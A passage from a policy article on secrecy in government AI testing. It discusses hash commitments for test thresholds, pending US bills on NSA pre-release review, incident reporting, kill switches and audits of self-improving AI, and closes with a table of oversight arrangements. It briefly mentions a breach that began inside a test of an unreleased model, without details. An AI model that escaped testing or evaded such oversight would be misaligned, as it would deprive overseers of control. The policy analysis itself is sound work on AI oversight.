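A late release also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the threshold the NSA publishes, six, is the one it used for every company at the time. Cryptographers have a standard solution, which uses a hash function to turn a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. Before testing Finch, the NSA would write the threshold and a long random number in a file and publish only the string. The random number stops outsiders from trying "five", "six" and "seven" until one matches. Years later, the agency would publish the file, and anyone could recompute the string. If the director had secretly used a lower threshold for Finch than for a rival, the published record would not support it.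 This method requires almost no resources, although no agency is publicly known to use it for AI tests.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would compel companies to report or submit to review, but most would inform officials more than the public. The most direct is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible extension of 30 days. The review would include chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

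That would give a secret test far more force than it has now. But the bill also directs the Commerce Department to write regulations, so some of the criteria might come out during the public comment period. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about capacity, but the government is largely responsible for the lack of clearances, and the bill could fix that by requiring agencies to sponsor some testers.

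*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. This evidence would come from the companies, so the government could not normally classify it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the bill, has been reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

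The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the department would consult academic researchers when setting the reporting thresholds, a role they don't have under Executive Order 14409. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

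A narrower bill would let CAISI ask developers who volunteer for testing how much of their AI research is done by their own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure with disclosure rules that the FTC would enforce.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and report any imminent risk on a short list within 72 hours. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because the government has restricted it twice. Still, a hearing would require officials to present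 their evidence to a judge who could reject it, which a private letter does not.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, so Trahan's version may do better there than the original, though Trump could veto it.

### Matching the arrangement to the problem

No arrangement solves every problem that secrecy causes, and a government that adopted the wrong one could spend a lot and change little.

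| Problem | Arrangement that helps most | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The public doesn't know what officials found | Unclassified summaries | Nobody outside has tested the finding |
| The test may contain mistakes | A cleared panel with a right to dissent | The public must trust the panel |
| The NSA both sets and applies the threshold | A research centre with a different sponsor | The government still pays the assessor |
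| Outsiders can't tell whether public tests are a good guide | Paired benchmarks | When the tests disagree, which one is wrong |
| Developers and testers won't share their secrets | Enclaves and remote analysis | Whether the methods work for frontier models |
| Officials never have to defend old decisions | Declassification dates, with a published hash | The answer comes too late for the model in question |
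| Dangerous incidents stay inside companies | Mandatory reporting and audits | Officials may keep the reports to themselves |

Summaries and cleared panels complement each other particularly well. People who read a summary learn what an assessment found but have no way to test it. A cleared panel can test the assessment, but everyone else has to take the panel's word. If the panel had to certify each summary, readers would learn the finding and know that outsiders free to object in public had compared it with the evidence.
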